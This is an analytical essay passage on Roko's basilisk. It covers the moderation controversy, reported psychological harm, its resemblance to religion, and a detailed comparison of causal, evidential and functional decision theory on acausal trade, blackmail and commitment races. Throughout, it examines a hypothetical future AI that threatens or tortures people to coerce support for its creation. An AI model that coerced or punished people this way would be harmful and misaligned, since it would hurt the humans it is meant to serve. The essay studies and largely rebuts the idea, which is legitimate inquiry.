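In 2014, Yudkowsky explained on Reddit why he thought the basilisk failed. He wrote that he did so "with some reluctance", because somebody else might see a way around the obstacle he was describing. He thought experts on an information hazard should never discuss it, even to explain why a particular proposal doesn't work. He said there were other obstacles, but he was keeping them to himself in case his reasoning had a flaw. He added that, as far as he knew, "nobody has actually been bitten by it".

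Suppose that a rebuttal would reduce D by r and increase s by e. Publishing it is worthwhile if r > eH. If H is still 1,000,000 and the rebuttal would prevent 20 units of distress, it is worth publishing as long as it makes a working version less than 1 in 50,000 more likely. If there is no limit to H, no rebuttal is worth publishing, however many people it would reassure, unless the risk of helping someone repair the argument is exactly zero. (This seems to me a better reason to distrust unlimited stakes than to distrust rebuttals.)

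The risk also depends on how many versions of the argument a rebuttal covers. If it shows only that an AI pursuing coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) wouldn't torture anyone, people can look for a version with a different AI. They couldn't do that if the rebuttal covered every version.

Keeping a rebuttal secret also has drawbacks, because nobody can check it and it reassures only people who already trust whoever has it. An anxious reader who learns that an expert is withholding further objections may take the secrecy as a sign that the danger is real.

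Bensinger thought Yudkowsky had handled the matter badly whether or not the argument could be repaired. If there was a chance it could be, Yudkowsky shouldn't have drawn attention to it by loudly rebuking Roko in a public thread. If it couldn't, continuing to ban the topic was an ineffective way to teach people to be careful with real information hazards.

This is a fair criticism of the rebuke and the long ban, but not of the deletion. Yudkowsky could have removed the post quietly and written to Roko in private, which would have served both of his stated purposes. The case for the ban also weakened once RationalWiki published the argument, because anyone could then find it. After that, the ban mainly made it harder to find people who disagreed with the argument.

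### The evidence of harm

There can't yet be any record of a future AI punishing people, so the available evidence concerns D. The earliest report is Roko's second-hand remark about nightmares at the Singularity Institute. He didn't name the person having them, who wished to remain anonymous. A commenter on Bensinger's post had the impression that the person the basilisk had "hideously upset" felt very strong emotions and was prone to anxiety and obsession. This may be the same person.

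Gwern, another LessWrong user, reported that only a few people on the forum seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders were so confident about who was affected without knowing any such people. His remark is only an impression, and a few people may have been badly frightened.

Horosphere, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, described such a fear at first hand in a post called "Roko's Basilisk may work on humans" and in comments on it, many of which Horosphere has since withdrawn. Horosphere at first uneasily dismissed the basilisk on CDT grounds, but then learned about FDT, "at which point it made sense". In the comments, Horosphere regrets never having had the choice not to learn about it, and says they wouldn't contribute to AI alignment even if they could, because of the basilisk. They also suggest that one could see the post itself as an attempt to appease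 it.

If Horosphere's account is accurate, the idea has affected what at least one person is willing to work on, which is a harm even if the argument is unsound. The account also suggests that learning some decision theory can make the fear worse. FDT explains how a future agent's policy could be linked to what you do now, but in the blackmail cases above, its followers refuse to pay. Someone who learns only the first point may be more frightened than someone who has never heard of FDT.

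The most widely reported case is Ziz LaSota's, a blogger once part of the rationalist community around LessWrong. In the New York Times article *They Fought Against A.I., Then People Started Dying*, Beam (2025) writes that she "could not stop thinking about the basilisk". LaSota wrote on her blog that she had come to expect every unfriendly AI to join in torturing her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world.

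This is almost the reverse of Roko's argument, in which a benevolent AI punishes people for doing too little to save the world. It is closer to the variants Yudkowsky said he was worried about, at least as a source of fear.

Six people, including two members of the group around LaSota, have died in violence that prosecutors suggest she was behind. When Beam wrote, prosecutors hadn't charged her with carrying out any of the killings, and no court had convicted anyone in the group. The charges against her included trespassing, obstruction and firearms offences, and her lawyer in one of the cases said she was innocent.

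According to Beam, both rationalists and their critics have linked LaSota's beliefs to the violence. But he writes that a mix of revenge and mental health problems seemed to motivate the killings more than ideology did, and he doesn't attribute any of them to the basilisk. One victim was a landlord who had been trying to evict members of the group, and prosecutors say that his killer wanted to stop him from testifying. The article is good evidence that the basilisk preoccupied LaSota, but not that it led to anyone's death.

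Even where the basilisk played a part, D should include only harm that wouldn't have happened without it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger, told Beam that if LaSota had never discovered rationalist ideas, there was about a 55% chance that she would be leading "a different cult". That is one person's guess, and it concerns the whole movement's ideas. Likewise, a person prone to obsessive fears who was distressed by the basilisk might have found something else to be afraid of.

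Neither Beam nor the Alignment Forum's article cites a survey of readers or a clinical report, so we can't estimate from them what share of people who hear the argument suffer for it. The individual reports aren't a representative sample either. People who found the argument silly had little reason to write about it, and some who found it frightening may have kept quiet because of the ban or because they didn't want to pass it on. The reports make it likely that D is above zero, and they describe distress much more clearly than bad acts.

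### The basilisk as implicit religion

Some of the fear may come from older ideas about judgement and punishment. The anthropologist Beth Singler discusses this connection in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* (2018). She treats expectations about the Singularity, imagined as a being with its own motives and aims, as an example of implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form even though those who hold them may not consider them religious.

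Singler writes that Roko's thought experiment caused "uproar and anxiety" on the forum, and she examines what it owes to older religious arguments. She sees a tension in the community's response, since its members openly deride religion and contrast it with the human rationality they say they want to perfect, yet they return to religious themes and stories.

The parallels include an immensely powerful being that judges people by what they did before it arrived. It spares those who gave enough and punishes the rest, and in some versions it brings the dead back to do so.

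Some of this resemblance may come from the retellings. Bensinger suspected that people described the basilisk as a version of Pascal's wager partly because they were tempted to reduce a strange idea to the closest religious trope. Roko himself concluded that nobody should build the AI, which isn't much like a call to worship. But most people know the argument from retellings, so Singler's interpretation may fit their reactions better than it fits Roko's post.

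The argument's resemblance to religion helps explain why it can frighten people who haven't followed the decision theory. They already know what it would mean for a powerful judge to punish them for something they failed to do. The resemblance doesn't make the argument less likely to be sound, because that depends on whether Roko's threat can work through prediction, as it is supposed to.

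## Whether a choice can count for more than its effects

Acausal trade and acausal blackmail both assume that a choice can matter through a link other than cause and effect. Causal decision theory (CDT) denies this. If CDT is right, nobody has a reason to trade with a partner whose choices they can't affect, and a future AI has no reason to punish people for what they did before it existed.

### The causal theorist's case

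Suppose you are deciding whether to make something for a partner in a distant galaxy, who may or may not make something for you. Nothing you do will ever reach the partner. Whether or not it helps you, you are better off keeping the resources you would have used, so you don't need to know what it does.

A friend who wants the best for you and can see what the partner is doing would hope that you keep your resources, whatever she sees. You know this without hearing from her, and it seems perverse to ignore advice that you know a better-informed friend would give. A friend who could see inside the boxes in Newcomb's problem would likewise want you to take both.

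The causal theorist accepts that people who help may get more help, just as people who take one box tend to get rich, but doesn't think such a correlation is enough to make an act rational. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute one form of this argument to the philosopher James Joyce. In this version, if a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, it is clearly irrational to give up smoking to get better news about the lesion. Taking one box is irrational for the same reason, since it can't put money in that box.

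In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes (up from 31% in 2009) and 31% towards taking one (up from 21%). The rest took other positions or none. Functional decision theory (FDT) has far less support than one-boxing. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a blog post by a critic, claims that you could count the academic decision theorists who adopt it on one hand.

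### Whether predictable losers can be rational

The usual reply is that followers of CDT do worse in Newcomb's problem and can predict that they will. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that everyone should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. If CDT were nonetheless the correct theory of rationality, loving parents would have a reason to hide decision theory textbooks from her.

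Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. A predictor could also give a million dollars to people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, but their wealth wouldn't show that they choose rationally.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabet predictor rewards a way of deciding, while Newcomb's predictor rewards taking one box, whatever your reason. They also think it begs the question to say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, since the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is irrational.

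They have a separate answer to the comparison with smoking. A follower of CDT would accept a binding commitment to take a single box if she could make it before the prediction, because it would raise her chance of a million dollars. She would turn down a binding commitment to give up smoking, even if she could make it before any cancer spread, because it would do nothing for her chance of survival. So the two problems must differ in some way that matters to the decision.

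A causal theorist can agree that committing early to taking one box differs from taking one box later, because only the early commitment causes the predictor to fill the box. Yudkowsky and Soares find it strange for a theory to recommend binding yourself to an act and then call the same act irrational if you had no chance to bind yourself. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept this.

Causal theorists and followers of FDT disagree about what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. The causal theorist says that a two-boxer who found $1,000 would have got nothing by taking one box, so she did as well as she could. The follower of FDT thinks she would have got a million. The same disagreement arises in a puzzle called Death in Damascus. Death, who predicts people very well, will be waiting tomorrow in whichever city he expects you to be in. You can stay in Damascus or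 pay to travel to Aleppo. Under CDT, once you are fairly sure which city you will choose, the other looks better. Under FDT, you will meet Death either way, so you stay and save the fare.

One can object that an FDT agent who stays isn't making the best response to her own belief that Death is in Damascus. In MIRI's dialogue *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Soares replied that this objection uses CDT's notion of a best response. Judging which response is best requires knowing what would follow from each one, and the theories disagree about that. But if "best" depends on which counterfactuals one accepts, the claim that FDT followers do better also needs a neutral measure of doing better.

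### The dollar and the ruined reputation

Schwarz looked for such a measure and didn't find one. He had refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he adapted his report into the 2018 review *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his central example, you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. You are also certain this will never happen to you again, so refusing won't deter future blackmailers.

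Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay the blackmailer. Under FDT, you shouldn't, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. He answers, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He grants that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

The example needs a remarkably accurate blackmailer. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and that she targets everyone who would pay. FDT then recommends refusing only if she wrongly targets fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. Say she wrongly targets one in 10 million.

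| Whose losses one averages | People who pay | People who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Those she blackmails | $1 | $1,000,000 |
| Everyone she considers blackmailing | $1 | $0.10 |

Schwarz prefers to compare how well each theory does in a given situation, however the situation came about, and by that measure the people who pay do much better. Yudkowsky and Soares also count the people the blackmailer left alone. Schwarz agrees that counting them makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime, but he says the best design depends on the environment. If somebody were set to punish followers of FDT, an engineer would be wise not to build one.

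A commenter on the review replied that no decision theory can protect you from someone who punishes you for holding it. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by claiming only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems. Roughly, a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that problem. But a causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem fails this test, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz concludes that no independent criterion of fairness exists on which FDT always outperforms its rivals.

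He also describes a case where FDT seems to do worse whichever way one counts. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice, and he followed FDT. Suppose a happy life is worth 100 to you, a miserable one 40, and never existing 0, and that there is an 80% chance your father's choice matches yours. FDT values having children at 0.8 × 40 = 32 and not having them at 0.2 × 100 = 20, so if you follow it, you have children and are miserable. But since you already exist, not having them would have given you 100.

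The same commenter argued that the case is inconsistent, because your father would have been miserable too, and would have had children only because of his own father, and so on back. Schwarz replied that he had never meant the match between generations to be perfect. With an imperfect match the case isn't contradictory, and he couldn't see even a statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better.

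A LessWrong user called dxu also replied to Schwarz, questioning the assumption that if you are being blackmailed, you are the real you. The user argued that if you are going to refuse, you are probably only the hypothetical version of yourself that the blackmailer considered before leaving the real one alone. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical.

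A more literal version of this reply has some merit. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* reports that many followers of FDT argue that you can't tell whether you are the person in Newcomb's problem or the predictor's simulation of that person. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the real person to get a million dollars. If you care about that person's money as much as your own, taking one box is better even under CDT, as long as the chance that you are the simulation is more than about 0.1%. But this argument works only if the predictor runs a simulation that could be having your experiences. If the predictor reasons about you in a more abstract way, you have no such reason to doubt that you are the real person. The argument also makes the link between your choice and the money causal, so it doesn't show that any other kind of link matters.

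Schwarz thinks a simpler way to build an agent that resists blackmail is to give a follower of CDT a sense of pride. In mechanical blackmail, where paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, a target who values taking the blackmailer down with him at more than $999,000 will refuse while still following CDT. Similarly, a prisoner who cares as much about her twin's sentence as about her own will cooperate. This could explain why people evolved to do these things without evolving to follow FDT. However, a vengeful agent may also carry out threats that are no longer useful, which CDT would otherwise give it no reason to do.

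### A bomb in plain view

The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), with higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death if you take that box. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted you would take the right box. She would have put no bomb there if she had predicted you would take the left box. As *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* retells the case, the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times, you are the only person left in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again.

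Under FDT, you should take the box with the bomb. A policy of taking the left box even when you see a bomb in it kills you once in a trillion trillion cases and costs nothing in the rest. A policy of taking the right box costs $100 almost every time, so it is better only if dying is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

Defenders reply that somebody with FDT's policy will almost certainly never see the bomb. They say MacAskill has picked the one case in which the policy fails, which is like criticizing someone for not buying a lottery ticket after stipulating that it would have won. But the person in front of the boxes can see the bomb, while someone who turns down a lottery ticket doesn't know it would win. MacAskill argues that if you are certain what each option will get you, you should take the one that gets you more.

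This objection has force, but in acausal blackmail it applies more to the threatener than to the target. The target hasn't received a letter or seen a bomb, and doesn't know whether the threatener exists. She is more like someone choosing before the predictor has acted, when CDT, EDT and FDT would all favour committing to a policy of refusing if she could. The threatener is more like the person looking at the bomb. It knows who refused, and it has to spend resources on a punishment that can no longer change anything. Anyone who finds it absurd to take the left box should find it just as absurd for a rational AI to punish people in order to have been the kind of AI that does.

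### When two systems run the same procedure

FDT tells an agent to consider everything that depends on the output of its decision procedure, so it matters what counts as an instance of that procedure. MacAskill argues that often there is no fact of the matter. Suppose two calculators are identical except that the second, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign wherever ours wouldn't and omits it wherever ours would. For 6288 + 1048, ours shows 7336 and the other shows −7336. Whether they are computing the same thing depends on what the sign means in the other country, which nothing inside the machine determines. If people there use it for positive numbers, the second calculator is doing the same computation in another notation. If they use it as we do, it is computing something different.

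For prediction, it is reasonable to answer that this doesn't matter, because anyone who knows the convention can work out either display from the other. But if being able to infer one output from the other is enough, it is hard to see how FDT differs from EDT, which goes by evidence alone. FDT needs a stricter notion of how outputs are connected to avoid giving up smoking because of the lesion.

A strict notion also has a drawback. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and who predicts your choice from your nationality. She may be quite accurate, but she isn't running anything like your decision procedure, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. People mostly predict each other in ways closer to this than to simulation. MacAskill also finds it implausible that FDT's advice should flip at some point as the predictor gradually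 shifts from relying on nationality to modelling your reasoning. Defenders respond that CDT's advice can flip in the same way, since a tiny physical change can alter what causes what.

Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that a full specification of FDT will need a theory of algorithmic similarity. FDT needs this theory even when both agents follow FDT. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes a puzzle in which 1,000 agents each know their own serial number and can't communicate. Any of them can pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1 million, and volunteers get nothing. Followers of CDT and EDT never volunteer, so they all get nothing.

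The version of FDT that chooses policies can do better. One of the best policies is "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does", but it is tied with the same policy for each of the other 999 agents. If the agents are identical, they all break the tie the same way, exactly one of them volunteers, and the other 999 get their million. If each of them instead picked a volunteer at random, there would be about a 37% chance that nobody picked themselves, and then they would all get nothing. The agents therefore have to implement the same decision theory identically, including how they break ties, which the theory leaves open. A distant trading partner might have broken the tie differently.

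### Supposing that a computation came out differently

A deeper problem for FDT is that it asks an agent to suppose things that are mathematically impossible. The agent evaluates each option by supposing that its decision procedure outputs that option, but a deterministic procedure has only one possible output for a given input. All but one of these suppositions are therefore logical counterfactuals.

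A small example shows how this can go wrong. A program chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note, and gets whichever it takes. Before choosing, it searches all proofs up to a certain length for a proof that if it takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the search can succeed even though the sentence looks false.

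1. Suppose the sentence has a short enough proof. The program finds it and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of the sentence is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true too, if only because its first part is false.
3. Therefore, if the sentence has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, which also makes two FairBots cooperate, the sentence does have a proof.

As long as the program can search far enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5. Nothing it has proved is false, but it has confused "I won't take the $10" with "taking the $10 would get me nothing". What it needed was the counterfactual "if I took the $10, I would get $10", and logic alone doesn't distinguish that from the useless statement it proved. (The version of updateless decision theory by Soares and Fallenstein described earlier avoids this particular trap, because it looks for a proof of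 the best outcome first.)

The difficulty also arises outside programs that search for proofs. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes a lawsuit against a robot that promised to deliver a pizza by the shortest route and took an hour. The customer produces a route that would have taken 15 minutes. The robot replies that the delivery would have taken six hours by that route. Nobody can check this against what happened, because the robot didn't go that way, and if the robot is deterministic, going that way was logically impossible.

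Schwarz raises three worries in his review. First, mathematicians accept that anything follows from a contradiction. By that reasoning, if FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, supposing that it recommends two-boxing implies both that box B is empty and that it contains a million dollars. Second, an agent that supposes a mathematical falsehood while remaining certain of basic arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities. Third, it isn't clear what else should change when we suppose that FDT gives a different answer to one problem. If its answers to other problems change too, it might recommend an act because of the advantages of a quite different act in another situation.

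Yudkowsky and Soares's formula assumes a graph of how changing a computation's output would affect everything else. They call obtaining this graph perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, but they describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians comfortably discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's output changed, and people manage to answer similar questions about each other.

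The comparison with mathematicians helps less than it seems to. Mathematicians can reason about both possibilities because they don't know which is true. An agent may be in the same position while it is still deliberating, but not once it can work out what it will do.

Jessica Taylor (jessicata on LessWrong) argues in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (2026) that the problem is philosophical as well as difficult. The title refers to a fable in which the mice agree that somebody should put a bell on the cat, but none of them can do it. Taylor's own view goes further. She thinks that the counterfactuals FDT needs don't exist and that nobody can adequately formalize the theory.

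Taylor first defines a "computational logical counterfactual", which supposes, for example, that a program gives an output other than its real one. Take a consistent mathematical theory that can reason about computer programs and prove the output of any program that halts. Such a theory can also prove that a program has only one output on a given input. So if a decision procedure outputs "refuse", adding the assumption that it outputs "pay" makes the theory inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything. To get a sensible answer, one would have to give up some of the mathematics, and the mathematics doesn't determine which part.

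One way to resist this argument is to specify by hand which facts change with a decision. *Operationalizing FDT* tries to define the operation of changing a logical fact, using Parfit's hitchhiker as its example. The case is simple enough that everyone can agree the driver's forecast should change with the hitchhiker's decision, but they already know what answer they want. An AI that wonders whether a distant mind is computing the same thing has nobody to draw the graph of these dependencies for it.

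Others reply that every decision theory has this problem. A deterministic agent can only do what it does, so CDT also evaluates acts that could not happen. They add that if physics is mathematical, physical counterfactuals are mathematical ones too.

Schwarz denies that CDT is in the same position. To consider what would happen if you took one box, you can imagine being a slightly different person whose decision procedure outputs "one box". Such a person is possible, so the supposition is false but not contradictory. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why FDT can't do the same. If you imagine only yourself running a different procedure, the predictor's forecast doesn't change, because she was forecasting the procedure you really have. To change her forecast, you have to suppose that your actual procedure gives a different answer. FDT therefore needs a kind of counterfactual that CDT can do without,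 though CDT may still need a better account of the counterfactuals it uses.

Taylor aims her argument at FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it, and explicitly not at timeless or updateless decision theory, but the argument still matters for acausal trade. In the logical theories, whether to trade depends on how much your helping raises the chance that your partner helps, and FDT calculates this with the graph that nobody knows how to draw. If Taylor is right, that number may not exist outside toy cases, rather than just being hard to estimate.

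### Trade without logical counterfactuals

Even a decisive refutation of FDT would not refute the evidential argument for acausal trade. EDT depends only on how strongly your helping indicates that your partner helps, and this can be estimated even if nobody can say what would happen if a computation came out differently. Oesterheld's argument for cooperating with distant agents who think like us can rely on this evidence alone.

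MacAskill's Scottish example isn't a problem for EDT either. An evidential theorist takes one box as long as she thinks her choice is evidence about what is in it, even if the correlation is based on nationality.

That last condition is a real limitation, because if you already know that you are Scottish and which way you are inclined, your choice may tell you nothing new about the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the tickle defence, which lets followers of EDT smoke in the lesion case, also leads them to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A follower of EDT who uses the defence to avoid the silly advice not to smoke may therefore lose her reason to trade. If she rejects it, she can trade, but she has to explain why her choice is still evidence when she knows her own inclinations so well. Schwarz mentions that some defenders of EDT, such as Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, argue instead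 that a real case like the smoking lesion would have to be highly unusual.

EDT supports acausal trade better than it supports Roko's threat. Suppose an AI that follows EDT has records of who donated. It already knows what each person did, so punishing someone would not be evidence of anything good, and it would keep its resources. Likewise, the EDT hitchhiker sees no point in paying after reaching the city. Someone could therefore accept acausal trade on evidential grounds without expecting punishment from an AI that has looked up who donated.

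Programs that can read each other's code have another way to cooperate. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes a relative of FairBot that searches at the same time for a reason to cooperate and a reason to defect. It cooperates if it first finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It defects if it finds that there is a proof of its opponent's defection that comes before any proof of its own defection. It cooperates with itself and defects against a program that always defects. The method never involves assuming that either program does something it doesn't do. But like the original FairBots, the program needs its opponent's code.

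### What accepting CDT rules out

If CDT is correct and the AI follows it, acausal blackmail fails because the AI has no motive to punish the donor, as it failed when Bob followed CDT. The donor's own acceptance of CDT doesn't protect her, since she would still give in, like Alice, if she were convinced of the threat. Her protection depends on which theory the AI follows, and somebody could build an AI that follows another theory even if CDT is the correct theory of rational choice.

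CDT also doesn't rule out threats that a threatener commits to in advance. Suppose that the head of an AI project announces today that its AI will punish everyone who refuses to contribute, and designs the AI so that it can't do otherwise. The announcement causes people to contribute by frightening them, so a follower of CDT can have good reason to make the threat, and its targets can have good reason to give in. Committing to the punishment can be worthwhile even though carrying it out later may achieve nothing.

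An AI that follows CDT could also do this for itself, but only from a certain date. Suppose it starts running in 2040 and can rewrite its own code that day. The rewrite will affect the expectations of anyone who later studies the new code, so the AI may gain by binding itself to punish those who then refuse its demands. It gains nothing by binding itself to punish people who decided in 2010 or 2030, because changing its code in 2040 can't affect what they expected. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this cut-off as a defect in CDT, since the AI would respond to predictions based on its new code and ignore equally accurate ones based on its old code. Roko's donors decide before the cut-off, so a causal reasoner has no reason to threaten them.

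## Whether the threat would be carried out, and whether refusing defeats it

Even if acausal reasoning is sound and the future AI uses it, Roko's donors could be safe. The AI might not find the punishment worth carrying out, or the donors might be able to make the threat pointless by refusing to respond to it.

### Why punish anyone afterwards?

The simplest objection to Roko's argument is that the AI has no incentive to punish anyone. By the time it exists, the donors have already given whatever they were going to give. Torturing them would take resources the AI could use for its goals, and wouldn't bring it into existence any sooner. Commenters on LessWrong made this objection at the time, and Yudkowsky called it the "most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk when he explained his view on Reddit in 2014.

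He also conceded that the objection doesn't refute the argument by itself, because it relies on causal decision theory (CDT), which also tells an agent to defect against its own copy. Yudkowsky had invented a decision theory to avoid that conclusion. He wrote that if you formalize blackmail the same way as the prisoner's dilemma, most challenges to mutual defection are also challenges to this objection.

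A LessWrong commenter compared the blackmail to a prisoner's dilemma. Punishing refusal is the blackmailer's version of cooperating, since it uses resources the blackmailer would rather keep. The blackmailer would most like the target to give in out of fear and never to have to punish anyone, just as a prisoner would most like to defect while the other cooperates. So if an agent cooperates because its choice is linked to its partner's, it might punish for the same reason, provided that its policy of punishing is linked to what the donors gave.

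One might think that the size of the cost matters. A superintelligence might find the punishment very cheap, and could make it cheaper still by punishing only a few refusers at random. But if the policy doesn't get anyone to give more, even a trivial cost is a waste, and if it gets enough people to give more, a large cost may be worth paying. The objection therefore comes down to whether donors respond to the policy. (An AI that wanted to hurt people for its own sake wouldn't need acausal reasoning, but then it would have no reason to spare those who donated.)

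### Ignoring every threat

Yudkowsky's stronger reply doesn't rely on CDT. It is his 2010 policy of accepting good acausal trades and ignoring acausal blackmail, which he called an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent would do better by changing only its own.

Suppose that when a donor gives in, the donor loses 100 units and the AI gains 100, and that when the AI punishes a donor, the donor loses 1,000 and the AI loses 10. The AI either has a policy of punishing refusal or doesn't. The donor either gives in to such policies or ignores them.

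| | Donor gives in to threats | Donor ignores threats |
|---|---|---|
| AI punishes refusal | AI gains 100, donor loses 100 | AI loses 10, donor loses 1,000 |
| AI never punishes | Neither gains or loses | Neither gains or loses |

The bottom-right cell is an equilibrium. If the AI started punishing refusal, it would lose 10. If the donor became someone who gives in to threats, nothing would change, because the AI makes none. Accepting good trades can be part of the same equilibrium, since an agent whose partner helps only in return would lose that help if it stopped helping.

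The top-left cell is also an equilibrium. The AI would lose its 100 by dropping the threat, and a donor who started refusing would lose 1,000 instead of 100. So proving that ignoring threats is an equilibrium wouldn't show that rational agents will ignore them.

The equilibrium depends on who adapts to whom. If the AI predicts the donor and then chooses its best policy, a donor who ignores threats loses nothing and a donor who gives in loses 100. If the donor works out the AI's policy and then chooses her best response, the AI gains 100 if its policy is to punish refusal and nothing otherwise. Refusing works in mechanical blackmail because the blackmailer adapts to the victim.

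As in mechanical blackmail, ignoring threats can be better even if the AI doesn't adapt perfectly. With these numbers, it is better as long as the AI is less than a tenth as likely to threaten a donor who ignores threats as one who gives in.

Derek Parfit described a policy close to Yudkowsky's in 1984. He imagined people who are "transparent", meaning that they can't deceive each other about how they are disposed to act. A "threat-fulfiller" always carries out threats, even when this makes them worse off, and can enslave people who always do what is best for themselves. Those people can protect themselves by becoming "threat-ignorers", since a threat-fulfiller has no reason to threaten someone who won't respond. Parfit thought it would probably be best for each of these people to ignore threats and keep their promises.

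However, Parfit didn't think this made it rational to ignore a threat that someone will certainly carry out. In his example, a man on a desert island enslaves another by threatening to blow them both up. The slave makes himself a threat-ignorer, which frees him. Later, the former master briefly forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb unless the former slave hands over a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats but irrational to act on it here. He also noted that the slave could free himself only because his master had "foolishly" not threatened to ignore any such change.

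### Attempts at a proof

In 2010, Yudkowsky had no formal proof of his claim, and thought that proving it would require a more developed version of timeless decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein later described an agent that searches for proofs and refuses to pay a blackmailer. But they assumed that the blackmailer checks what the agent will do before acting, and much of the dispute is about whether threateners do this.

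Another approach is to ask what deal agents should reach when some of them can make threats. Some mathematical answers reward threats. One is the CoCo value, which applies to games in which players can pay each other. It gives each player what that player would get without an agreement, plus an equal share of what the players could gain by agreeing. A player can therefore get a better deal by making disagreement worse for the other player, for instance by building a torture device.

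A LessWrong contributor devised an alternative called the ROSE value. Suppose you give every player buttons that destroy other players' utility without reducing the presser's own. The ROSE value assigns each player the same payoff as before, however powerful the buttons are.

This result partly achieves what Yudkowsky wanted, but it assumes that the players' options and payoffs are common knowledge and that they can pay each other and keep to a deal. Roko's donor and AI have no such arrangement. The contributor proved that the solution is unique only for the case where one player can do nothing but pay the other, and had no argument that agents would arrive at it from more basic principles of rational behaviour. The solution describes a good agreement for agents who want to discourage threats, but the result doesn't show that every rational agent would adopt it.

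### The race to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) explains how a threatener might avoid adapting to its target. He considers agents that look only at the consequences of their options, regardless of how those options arose. He calls them cowards because they usually give in to credible threats, and bullies because they threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate.

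When two agents meet, whichever commits first has a large advantage. In the game of chicken, the first driver to throw out her steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Each agent therefore wants to commit as early as possible, before it has thought much about the other.

An agent is "first" here if it commits before learning what the other has committed to, and the other learns of its commitment before deciding. This order can differ from the order in time. An AI that starts running in 2040 could in principle be first even if the other agent made her decision in 2030, provided she worked out the AI's policy before deciding and the AI fixed that policy without considering how she would respond.

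In the table above, the AI wants to commit to the top row and the donor to the right-hand column. If both do so without regard to each other, they end up in the top-right cell, the worst one for both. Suppose each fixes its policy independently and chooses the tough policy half the time. Each cell then has a 25% chance, so the AI gains 22.5 units on average and the donor loses 275.

So the AI does better than if it never punished anyone, even though a quarter of the time it carries out a punishment that benefits nobody. With these numbers, committing blindly benefits the AI as long as the chance that the donor ignores threats is below 10 in 11, or about 91%. The AI could therefore end up carrying out a seemingly senseless punishment because of a commitment that looked sensible when it was made.

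The same calculation counts against the donor's policy of ignoring threats. If the AI punishes refusal half the time whatever she does, she loses 50 units on average by giving in and 500 by ignoring the threat. Ignoring threats helps her only if it makes the AI less likely to threaten her.

Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining could make the race more intense. Other agents are predicting your thoughts and acting on their predictions, so you can't bluff. If you think for longer, you may also learn about their commitments and give in to them. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. But no real agent can work out everything that follows from its commitments, so it has to decide how long to think before making them.

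One way to resist is to avoid finding out what the other side has committed to, like a blindfolded driver in a game of chicken. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) used this idea, arguing that an agent could resist acausal influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the method might stop a small conflict between two commitments from turning into a disaster. Ignorance also doesn't prevent a crash if both drivers have already committed to going straight.

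Yudkowsky's answer to Kokotajlo was to give in only some of the time. Suppose two people can split $10 if they agree on how, and otherwise get nothing. Yudkowsky thinks $5 each is fair, but the other person has committed to demanding $6. He would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other person would get slightly less than $5 on average and gain nothing by having committed early. If the demand were $9, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/9. Two people who honestly disagree a little about what is fair would still usually make a deal.

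Roko's donor therefore doesn't have to refuse every time, since the AI loses on average by threatening her if she gives in less than one time in eleven.

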